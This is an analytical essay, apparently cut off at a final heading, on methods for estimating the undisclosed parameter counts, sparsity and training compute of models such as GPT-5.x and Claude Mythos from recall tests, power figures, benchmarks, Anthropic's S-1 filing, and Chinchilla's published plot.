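Two independently trained models rarely make the same mistake about an obscure fact. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong, a strong sign that they share weights. Consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer to less than 10% of such questions, like unrelated models, so OpenAI may have retrained the base model each time. The comparisons use a few dozen questions or fewer, but they provide evidence about the order of training stages, which can't be determined from aggregate figures.

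GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro allow a rough check of the size estimates. Li thinks they share a base model and differ only in later training. If so, they should be the same size, but the central estimates are 1.1 and 2.4 trillion parameters.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) tests memory of famous texts instead of using factual questions. Nikolić had models supply the next word of fragments from 37 texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the U.S. Constitution. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts, so differences in how well models remember them should come mainly from size. To check this, Nikolić ranked the texts by difficulty for each model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91, against 0.43 for four obscure texts.

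The method has three steps:

1. For each text, measure how often the model gets the next word right, using 100 fragments at each of six lengths from 4 to 24 tokens. Record the accuracy both as it is and after subtracting the model's accuracy on the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model.
2. Reduce these to a single index, z, with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that varies most between models.
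3. Fit a curve to 19 dense open-weight models of known size. In billions of parameters, the result was N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z).

The curve has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of 2, so half the predicted size serves as a lower bound. Nikolić gets a second bound by comparing models in pairs. For example, if a closed model does significantly better across the texts than a dense model of 111 billion parameters, Nikolić infers that the closed model has at least 111 billion. The published bound is the higher of the two.

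A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each word, so the argument is that it shouldn't remember more than a dense model with the same total. Nikolić tested this on 16 open-weight mixtures of experts, and all 16 lower bounds fell below the true totals, at 11 to 86% of them. That is encouraging, though 16 successes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 17%. Nothing guarantees that the bound will hold. For WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and only halving that estimate made the bound valid.

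Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion. The bound was 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 217 billion for GPT-5.3. It was 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which Nikolić took as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger and was improving them in other ways.

Three OpenAI models with the same bound of 111 billion parameters could easily differ in size by a factor of 2 or more. In the validation results, four of the open mixtures of experts also got a bound of exactly 111 billion, and their true totals range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. The number recurs because it's the size of Cohere's Command A, one of the dense models in the comparison.

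Nikolić's lower bounds are often too low to narrow Li's ranges. Li's range for GPT-5.4 starts at 334 billion, three times Nikolić's bound. For Sonnet 4.6, though, the bound raises the lower end from 240 to 405 billion. The two methods contradict each other on Sonnet 4. Its accuracy of 51.1% corresponds to about 50 billion parameters on Li's line, with a 90% range that would reach about 160 billion, but Nikolić's lower bound is 405 billion. The model's high refusal rate explains this well, since a model that declines to name an obscure researcher may still complete a line of *Hamlet*. Comparing the two methods can therefore identify models whose refusals have distorted the recall estimate.

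### From total and active parameters to a sparsity ratio

Recall seems to depend more on total parameters than on active ones. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense if a model stores facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for most tokens.

The cost of processing a prompt depends mainly on active parameters. The model handles all the tokens of a long prompt together, so reading the weights takes little time per token and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each token needs about two operations per active parameter, plus attention. For a prompt of n tokens, the delay before the first word of the answer is roughly

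$$T(n) \approx t_0 + \frac{2N_{\text{active}}}{F}\,n + c\,n^2$$

where t₀ is a fixed delay, F is the number of operations per second that the chips actually achieve, and c depends on the attention design. By timing prompts of several lengths, an analyst can separate the middle term from the other two. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the delay curved upward with prompt length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but not for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Anyone who compared the two families on a single very long prompt would have mistaken attention for parameters. And F is still unknown, because it depends on the type and number of chips.

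Dividing the total by the active count gives the sparsity ratio, which is an architectural choice the developer never announced. Suppose that recall suggests 1 trillion total parameters and prompt timing suggests 50 billion active ones, for a ratio of 20. Li's error for the total is a factor of 3.2. For estimates from price and speed, Li cites an uncertainty of 2× or more, so a factor of 2 is the most favourable case. If the errors are independent, they combine as

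$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 3.2)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 3.9$$

| Error in active parameters | Combined error | Range for a ratio of 20 | Range if both errors are at their worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.9× | 5 to 77 | 3 to 128 |
| 3× | 5.0× | 4 to 99 | 2 to 192 |

Even the widest range excludes a dense model, whose ratio is 1, but even the narrowest reveals little about how sparse the model is. The narrowest range includes Llama 4 Scout, with a ratio of 6, DeepSeek-V3 (18), Beam (21), gpt-oss-120b (23) and Kimi K2 (31). A competitor would learn that the developer uses a mixture of experts, which it would probably have assumed anyway.

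The inference also depends on recall following total parameters as closely as Li's percentages suggest. Sturgeon and Chan pointed out that most of the mixtures of experts have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that by itself lowers the correlation with active parameters. In Li's first version, the median error was 1.49× when predicting from total parameters and 1.69× from active ones, a much smaller difference than the percentages suggest. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, but Li's line predicts 18 billion. Li suspects that refusals lowered its score, but if recall partly follows active parameters, the method will make very sparse models look less sparse than they are.

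An estimate of the active parameter count is useful even without the ratio, because combining it with an estimate of training compute gives an estimate of the number of training tokens.

### Other companies' models as calibration

Both memory tests need open-weight models to produce a parameter count. A score of 82.6% indicates a model's size only when compared with the scores of models of known size on the same questions. A competitor's release of weights can therefore make a closed model's size easier to estimate, even if its developer publishes nothing about it.

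The gain would be largest for the biggest models. Li's calibration has only two sizes at or above 1 trillion parameters, the Kimi K2 models at about 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. The central estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the larger of these, so it depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. An open-weight model of 4 or 5 trillion parameters would test that directly, and the revised line would also apply to every closed model whose answers Li has kept.

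Nikolić's pairwise test has a similar limit, because its largest dense models have 405 billion parameters. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all beat them, so their lower bounds stop at 405 billion. A larger dense model could raise those bounds, but new open-weight models at that scale are nearly all mixtures of experts, whose factual recall per parameter varies too much for a reliable comparison.

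More calibration models won't remove errors caused by differences between open and closed training. If a closed developer repeats its reference texts more often, or licenses archives that open developers lack, its models will recall more facts per parameter and their estimated sizes will be too high. Training mostly on synthetic reasoning problems would make the estimates too low. Researchers can use open releases to measure how much such choices matter among open models, but they can only check whether the calibration line holds for a closed developer's models if that developer discloses a parameter count.

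## GPT-4 and the frontier models of 2026: compute inferred from clusters, time and money

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph in the report shows that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. Readers can see how accurate the prediction was, but not how many operations GPT-4's training run took, because the compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1.

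When developers don't disclose a model's parameter count, token count or chip-hours, outsiders have to estimate its training compute from leaks, the power supplied to its cluster, benchmark scores and companies' financial accounts.

### GPT-4: an estimate from a leak

In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that later examined DeepSeek's costs, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at an MFU of 32 to 36%. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations per second, so the midpoints give:

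- Capacity of the hardware: 25,000 × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Compute: 6.4 × 10²⁵ × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked ranges for training days and utilization give estimates between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵, narrow enough that the figure would easily have earned Epoch's "Confident" grade if OpenAI had published those numbers. But Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, because the duration and hardware come from secondhand reporting. That grade allows the estimate to be off by a factor of 31 either way, a range from roughly Chinchilla's compute to 17 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about whether the leak is accurate.

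Other evidence fits the estimate, but none of it is very strong. The same SemiAnalysis report gave about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, for which 6ND is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This match is weak evidence because the source, or SemiAnalysis, could have calculated one set of figures from the other.

In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more. The leaked run comes to 57 million A100-hours, so it would have cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.75 per hour. At $1 per hour it would have cost $57 million, and the rest would have to have gone on experiments or failed runs.

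In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a keynote that about 8,000 H100s could train a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters in 90 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia sold Microsoft the chips OpenAI used, so Huang may well have known the real numbers, but he could also have been repeating press reports.

OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. The estimate is probably right to within a factor of 3, mostly because Altman and Huang had good reason to know and neither said anything that conflicts with it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. GPT-4 appears to fit this pattern, but that should not count as evidence for the estimate, which is itself one of the few data points behind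 the pattern.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Sometimes there isn't even a leak. Epoch AI then falls back on the model's test results. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, and for each benchmark fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. In its simplest form, with s as the share of questions a model gets right:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}C)}}, \qquad \log_{10}\hat{C} = \frac{\ln\frac{s}{1-s}-a}{b}$$

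The left-hand equation is the fitted curve, and the right-hand one inverts it to give the compute that would typically produce a given score. Epoch repeats this for many benchmarks, holds some scores back to test the fit, and combines the result with whatever is known about the developer's hardware.

The inversion works best in the middle of the curve, so an old, nearly solved benchmark gives a poor estimate of a new model's compute. If b is 2, an error of two percentage points at a score of 50% changes the compute estimate by about 10%. At 95%, the same error changes it by 50 to 80%, because the curve has flattened and large differences in compute barely change the score.

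A larger problem is that scores depend on data and methods as well as compute. To limit this, Epoch compared leading 2024 models only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But this requires assuming how efficient the developer was in order to estimate its compute. If the developer had better data than was used for the reference models, the method will attribute the resulting gain in scores to extra compute.

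Inferring training compute from a model's performance can put models in the wrong order. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch attributes the improvement to new reinforcement-learning methods, which it estimates can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

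Epoch AI also warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. A model whose compute was estimated from its benchmark scores will sit close to the fitted curve whatever its true compute, so including it makes the relationship look tighter than it is. The estimates also can't show that a developer got unusually good results for its compute, because the method assumes the results were typical.

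### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5: from megawatts to FLOP

Vladimir Nesov, who made the gpt-oss estimate, approached the frontier models of early 2026 through their power supply. Nesov put the total computing capacity of a leading AI company in late 2025 at 1 to 2 gigawatts and supposed that 300 megawatts of it went to pretraining one model. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Both clusters have a combined 8-bit peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With three months of training at 40% utilization:

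$$C \approx 4\times10^{20} \times 0.40 \times 7.9\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 1.3\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 60 times the estimate for GPT-4. Nesov thought it was probably the scale of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and possibly of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Estimating the number of chips from power is fairly safe. Epoch's formula for power draw, without the allowance for cooling, gives 1,274 watts per H100, including its share of the server. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run about 235,000 chips. Nesov's lower figure of 200,000 leaves power for networking equipment.

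The assumption of 40% utilization is much less safe. As with gpt-oss, applying it to the chips' 8-bit peak speed gives about twice the speed that DeepSeek and Meta reported. At Behemoth's 390 trillion operations per second per chip, Nesov's cluster would have performed 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, about half the estimate.

Numerical precision also affects the comparison with GPT-4. Nesov applied the same assumption, three months of training at 40% of peak speed, to each year's largest clusters: 20,000 to 25,000 A100s for 2023, 32,000 H100s for 2024, 100,000 for 2025 and 200,000 for 2026. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the estimates use peak 16-bit speed for 2023 and peak 8-bit speed from 2024 on. If actual speeds didn't double with the peak, compute has grown closer to thirtyfold than sixtyfold since GPT-4.

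### From FLOP to parameters and tokens

To turn compute into a model size, Nesov needed a ratio of tokens to active parameters, and built one from other developers' research. Meta's experiments for Llama 3.1 suggested about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model. Published experiments on mixtures of experts suggested that the best ratio is three times higher at a sparsity ratio of 8. That makes 120, and so:

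$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.3\times10^{27}}{6\times120}} \approx 1.3\times10^{12}$$

An active count of 1.3 trillion, multiplied by 8, gives a total of about 10 trillion parameters. Multiplied by 120, it gives 160 trillion training tokens. (Dividing the compute by six times the rounded 1.3 trillion gives 167 trillion.)

The table separates the links in the chain by where they come from.

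| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Company's total capacity, late 2025 | 1–2 GW | Inferred from data-center reports and growth trends |
| Power for one pretraining run | 300 MW | Assumed |
| Number of chips | 200,000 H100s or equivalent | Inferred from power per chip |
| Peak speed per H100 | about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s | Reported by Nvidia, but use of 8-bit is assumed |
| Length of the run | 3 months | Assumed |
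| Utilization | 40% | Assumed |
| **Training compute** | **1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP** | Calculated |
| Sparsity ratio | 8 | Assumed |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | Assumed, from research on other models |
| **Active parameters** | **1.3 trillion** | Calculated |
| **Total parameters** | **10 trillion** | Calculated |
| **Training tokens** | **160 trillion** | Calculated |

Only the peak speed is a published specification, and it describes a chip that Anthropic may not even have used for the run.

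The sparsity ratio drew the most argument. One reader asked why the leading companies would stay near 8, roughly the ratio in the GPT-4 leak, when open-weight models had moved to 20 or 30. Nesov replied that the Chinese developers of those models had too little compute to activate many parameters, so they compensated with more experts. For a fixed total size, activating more parameters gives a better model, and a company with enough compute would do that.

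Hardware memory also limits model size. At 4 bits per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, which fits in the 14 terabytes of a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nesov estimates that models of up to about 27 trillion parameters could still run at an acceptable speed on two such racks. So 10 trillion parameters is feasible, but so are many other sizes. The recall-based estimate for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, is also too wide to single out 10 trillion.

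### Deducing a recipe and assuming one

A competitor can learn the ratio DeepSeek chose for DeepSeek-V3 by dividing the published tokens by the published active parameters, which gives 400 tokens per active parameter. The corresponding figure for Mythos, 120, is Nesov's assumption. Nesov's calculation would be the same even if Anthropic had actually used 1,000 tokens per parameter on the same cluster.

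The table keeps compute at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and applies other recipes to show how much depends on this choice. For a recipe from a real model, it uses that model's ratio of tokens to active parameters and its sparsity.

| Recipe applied | Tokens per active parameter | Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1 | 3.3T | 3.3T | 66T |
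| Llama 3.1 405B | 38.5 | 1 | 2.4T | 2.4T | 91T |
| Nesov, for 2026 | 120 | 8 | 1.3T | 11T | 161T |
| Nesov, for a sparser model | 240 | 30 | 0.95T | 29T | 228T |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 18 | 0.74T | 13T | 294T |
| Beam | 1,017 | 21 | 0.46T | 9.9T | 469T |

The active parameter count and the token count each vary by a factor of 7, and total compute varies by a factor of 12. Beam's recipe gives almost the same total compute as Nesov's, with a third as many active parameters and three times the tokens. Even if Anthropic confirmed that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, that wouldn't show that Nesov had the training ratio right.

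Some of these rows are less plausible than others. Nesov assumed that about 200 trillion different tokens exist for pretraining, so the last three recipes would require repeating data. A dense model of 3.3 trillion parameters would be very expensive to run. But these arguments depend on what a sensible developer would do, and a competitor's recipe is interesting mostly where it differs from that.

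The assumptions are useful for forecasting. A government planning for the power demand or chip supply of the next generation may want to know roughly how large a well-designed model could be, and a published recipe is the right way to estimate that. Nesov mainly used the calculation this way, projecting model sizes for each year to 2031. The calculation becomes misleading when someone quotes "10 trillion parameters and 160 trillion tokens" as facts about Mythos that outsiders have uncovered.

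Halving the compute would matter less than changing the recipe. It would lower the number of active parameters only from 1.3 to 0.95 trillion and the number of training tokens from 160 to 114 trillion.

### The compute expense in Anthropic's prospectus

Financial figures are another way to estimate how many chips a company has. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its stock-market listing, is better evidence than a leak because a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, describe the annual accounts as audited and the results for the first nine months of 2026 as unaudited.

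Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter and calls compute the company's largest operating expense.

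News reports on the filing give enough growth rates and ratios to reconstruct most of the other quarters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when revenue was $376 million. That is $0.94 billion, which leaves $1.39 billion for the second quarter. Parekh also reports that second-quarter compute costs rose 300% over the following year. That puts the second quarter of 2026 at four times $1.39 billion, or $5.56 billion, in agreement with Forlini. Strauss and O'Reilly report a 77% increase in the third quarter of 2026, which brings that quarter's costs to about $9.8 billion.

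The quarterly totals are therefore easy to recover. The split between training and serving is harder to recover because compute and infrastructure are reported as a single line. Anthropic's own measure of "compute efficiency" doesn't separate the two either. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at 2.08 for the second quarter, from $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs, but a company could raise that ratio by serving its users more cheaply or by training less.

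A profit margin could reveal the split if its definition were clear. Palazzolo cites a margin of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Compute took 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so a margin that high must exclude much of it. If the 85% is the margin on serving customers and applies to that quarter, serving cost at most $1.7 billion. That would leave at least $3.8 billion of compute for training, research and anything else the margin excludes.

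*OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter's comparison of the two companies, gives Anthropic a 40% margin after paying for inference. Applied to the second quarter of 2026, this margin would mean $7.0 billion for serving, more than the company's whole compute expense, so it must describe another period or use another definition. The newsletter puts training costs at $4.1 billion for Anthropic and at $13 billion to $25 billion for OpenAI, "depending on how you count". Because the counting method alone can nearly double OpenAI's figure, a training cost is hard to use without knowing what it includes.

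Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to require AI companies to report token volumes, along with revenue and cost per token. They compare these figures to the production volumes and costs that oil companies already report, and argue that without them investors can't judge whether computing capacity will earn a return. The disclosure would also let both investors and competitors work out roughly what a company spends on training and research. They could multiply tokens served by cost per token to get the cost of serving, then subtract that from total compute spending.

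### From dollars to a single run

The prospectus allows a rough check on Nesov's starting point of 1 to 2 gigawatts. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $1.16 billion in the first half, which leaves $3.4 billion for the second half. If revenue was still rising, at least $1.7 billion came in the fourth quarter. Tully reports that Anthropic then took in about 67 cents per dollar of infrastructure costs, but also gives this ratio as 0.69, though the two figures should match. Compute therefore cost at least $2.5 billion that quarter and, if spending kept growing, no more than the $3.4 billion spent on it in the following quarter.

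At $2 per H100-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, that pays for 570,000 to 770,000 H100s running around the clock. At Nesov's 1,500 watts per chip, they would draw 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts. This is at or just below the bottom of Nesov's range, which is decent agreement given that the two methods share almost no inputs. It supports the company total but has no bearing on the 300 megawatts for one run.

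Suppose an analyst wanted to estimate a single run from the $8.945 billion of the first half of 2026. The calculation needs a price, a speed and the share of spending that went to the run:

$$C_{\text{run}} = \frac{\text{expense} \times \text{share}}{\text{price per chip-hour}} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{FLOP/s per chip}$$

Denain and Wu considered $1.50 to $3.00 a plausible price for an H100-hour. Training speeds for Meta's Llama 4 models range from 227 trillion operations per second for Scout to 390 trillion for Behemoth. The final run's share could reasonably be anywhere from 3 to 30%. The low end follows from Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute, if research was a third of the total. The high end comes from Nesov's figure of 300 megawatts out of one gigawatt.

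| Quantity | Range | Error either way |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | $8.945 billion | none |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50–$3.00 | 1.4× |
| Speed per chip | 227–390 trillion FLOP/s | 1.3× |
| Share spent on the run | 3–30% | 3.2× |
| **Compute of the run** | **7 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP** | **5.9×** |

The result ranges from about three times GPT-4's estimated compute to twice Nesov's figure for Mythos. None of that uncertainty comes from the expense, the only number taken from the prospectus, so knowing it to the nearest dollar wouldn't narrow the range. The expense does set an upper limit. If all of it had gone to one run, at the lowest price and highest speed in the table, the run would have reached 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anyone who claims that Anthropic used more compute than that on a model in those six months has to show that the money came from outside this expense.

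Even the price is less certain than the table suggests. Forlini reports that Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, so dividing its spending by an H100 price gives only a hypothetical number of H100s. Prices also vary by contract. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of short-term compute, priced well above its long-term contracts. If long-term compute was $2 an hour and short-term compute was double that, an analyst who applied $2 to the full $9.8 billion would overstate the chip-hours by a third.

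Anthropic used to record most cloud costs as capacity became available, whether or not it used the chips. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, it now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads those costs over time. A quarter's expense will therefore become a less and less reliable guide to how much computing Anthropic did that quarter.

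The filing's future commitments are even less useful for this purpose. Forlini totals them at $542–567 billion, Tully at $630 billion and Parekh at about $800 billion, presumably because each counted different contracts. The agreements in Forlini's total begin between 2026 and 2031, some last up to 20 years, and the chips will serve customers as well as train models.

### Why a company's total doesn't identify a run

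OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though the company's total spending on research compute grew. Epoch estimates that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who scaled up GPT-4.5's run in proportion would probably have overestimated GPT-5's compute, putting it at 1.8 times that of GPT-4.5.

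Its explanation is that OpenAI had found better returns in post-training but couldn't yet apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more suitable data and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. So it post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. Much of the growing research budget could go to experiments while the final training run shrank.

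Epoch's spending figures also depend on assumptions. For 2024, The Information reported $3 billion for training models and $1 billion of "research compute amortization". Epoch doubled the second figure because it assumed that OpenAI writes off its chips over two years, which brought the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI wrote them off over four years, the total would be $7 billion. Spending rises under either assumption, so the argument holds.

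GPT-4.5's run was also a small part of the $5 billion total, at roughly 4 to 10%. Epoch's illustration uses about $200 million for its pretraining, while a note to the same post suggests slightly less than the $500 million it gives for xAI's Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and Behemoth's speed, $200 million to $500 million would buy 1.4 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's rule for clusters gives 6 × 10²⁶ for a 2025 model, and Nesov thought GPT-4.5 was probably at that scale. A more realistic utilization would close at least half of the gap between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and Nesov's figure.

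Even exact compute figures for every run wouldn't settle which compute to count toward which model. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training data. The answer can change the total more than any of the errors above. For Llama 4 Maverick, counting a single pass of Behemoth over all the training tokens would raise the total almost sevenfold, even without the compute used to train Behemoth.

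## The Chinchilla plot: recovering experimental data from a published figure

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, plotted the results of its 400-odd training runs but didn't include a table of them. It gave a rule, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and the five fitted constants in the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

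In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered data for 245 of the runs from one of the plots. Their analysis confirmed the rule but found that the five numbers were wrong.

### Reading the runs off the page

Many scientific plots are vector graphics, which means that the file stores drawing instructions, including the coordinates of every dot, instead of pixels. The plot that Besiroglu's team used has one dot per training run. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. The team worked in three steps:

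1. Convert the PDF to SVG, a text format that lists each dot's coordinates and fill colour.
2. Use the axis labels to turn the coordinates into parameters and FLOP.
3. Match each dot's colour to the plot's colour scale to get the loss.

Dividing a run's compute by six times its parameters then gives its training tokens, which the plot doesn't show.

Loss is the least precise of these quantities. The colour scale has 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5, so neighbouring shades differ by about 0.36%, or roughly 0.01. The model size axis has labels but no tick marks, so Besiroglu's team assumed that the middle of each label marked its value. If that was slightly off, every size would be wrong by about the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues later tested this kind of error by multiplying all the parameter counts by a constant. This changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the new ratio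 still stayed constant as compute grew.

The blog Shape of Code, in a post also called *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the coordinates directly from the PDF and reported errors in the team's extraction. A later extraction from a different plot, described below, gives a better idea of whether such errors matter.

### Two mistakes in the original fit

Besiroglu's team refitted the formula to 240 of the runs. They left out five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar compute. They also found more digits of the original coefficients in comments in the Chinchilla paper's TeX source, the publicly available file used to typeset it.

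| Coefficient | Meaning | Printed | In the source file | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no model could avoid | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | Scale of the penalty for too few parameters | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks with size | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | Scale of the penalty for too few tokens | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
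| β | How fast that penalty shrinks with data | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The printed coefficients fitted the recovered runs badly, partly because of rounding. The formula raises D, the number of training tokens, to the power β, so a small change in β matters when D is large. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data penalty 13% too large. This adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, several times the error from reading colours.

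The other mistake was in the fitting. An optimizer adjusts the coefficients step by step and stops when further steps improve the fit too little. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors, Sebastian Borgeaud, confirmed this after Besiroglu's team published their first version.

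Early stopping also explains an oddly narrow interval in the original paper. The best model size grows as compute to the power a = β/(α+β), and Hoffmann's team gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. They calculated it by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of their runs. Each refit stopped close to where it started, so the results hardly differed.

The refit's interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original interval would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. The refit used 240, so that comes to 600,000, and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The unrounded width of 0.046 gives about 508,000, which doesn't change the conclusion. A reader could have noticed a problem without extracting any data, because the digits in the source file give a = 0.4565, which is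 outside the original interval.

### How a rounded exponent changes the best ratio

For a given compute budget C, the formula's best model size is

$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The budget for Chinchilla was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². With the printed coefficients:

- Exponent: 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.4516
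- G: (138.2 / 115.0)^(1/0.62) = 1.345
- Parameters: 1.345 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4516 = 32 billion
- Tokens: 9.6 × 10²² / (3.2 × 10¹⁰) = 3.0 trillion, or 93 per parameter

The next table repeats this for all three sets of coefficients, and adds the ratio at the budget of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Coefficients | Best size | Best token count | Tokens per parameter | Same, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
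| Printed | 32B | 3.0T | 93 | 139 |
| Source file | 40B | 2.4T | 59 | 85 |
| Refit | 72B | 1.3T | 18 | 17 |

Nearly all of the rounding error comes from β. The digits in the source file give a ratio of 59. Rounding β alone raises it to 88, while rounding α alone raises it only to 62. The original paper gives 40 billion parameters as this method's prediction for the budget. The printed coefficients would give 32 billion, so Hoffmann's team must have used the unrounded ones, and the rounding affected only readers who relied on the printed values.

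Restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a formula fits the data) between the printed coefficients and the refit, but the ratio is still more than three times too high because of the early stop. An analyst who checked only the fit to the existing runs could easily have thought that rounding was the whole problem.

The error had little effect on DeepMind's own model. Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best size in two other ways, both of which gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The three methods suggested a size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, with the low end coming from the faulty fit, and the team chose 70 billion.

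But other people had used the faulty coefficients. Epoch AI's web version of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists several examples. Sardana and colleagues used the coefficients to work out how much to overtrain a model that will serve many users. Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh a model's carbon footprint against its loss, and Corrêa and colleagues to choose the size and training time of a small open model, TeenyTinyLlama. The blogger nostalgebraist used them in a popular essay to argue that developers might run out of training data, a worry that grows if the formula overestimates how many tokens a model needs.

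The one-sentence summary of the experiments was right, so nobody could have found the mistake from it. The plot revealed much more because it showed the individual runs. A competitor could have used the same dots to study DeepMind's experiments without paying to run them, but here outsiders used them to correct an error that had spread through other people's work.

A plot's axes limit what data can be recovered from it. Even a perfect extraction from OpenAI's graph of GPT-4's loss would give each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

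### Extraction at the precision of the drawing software

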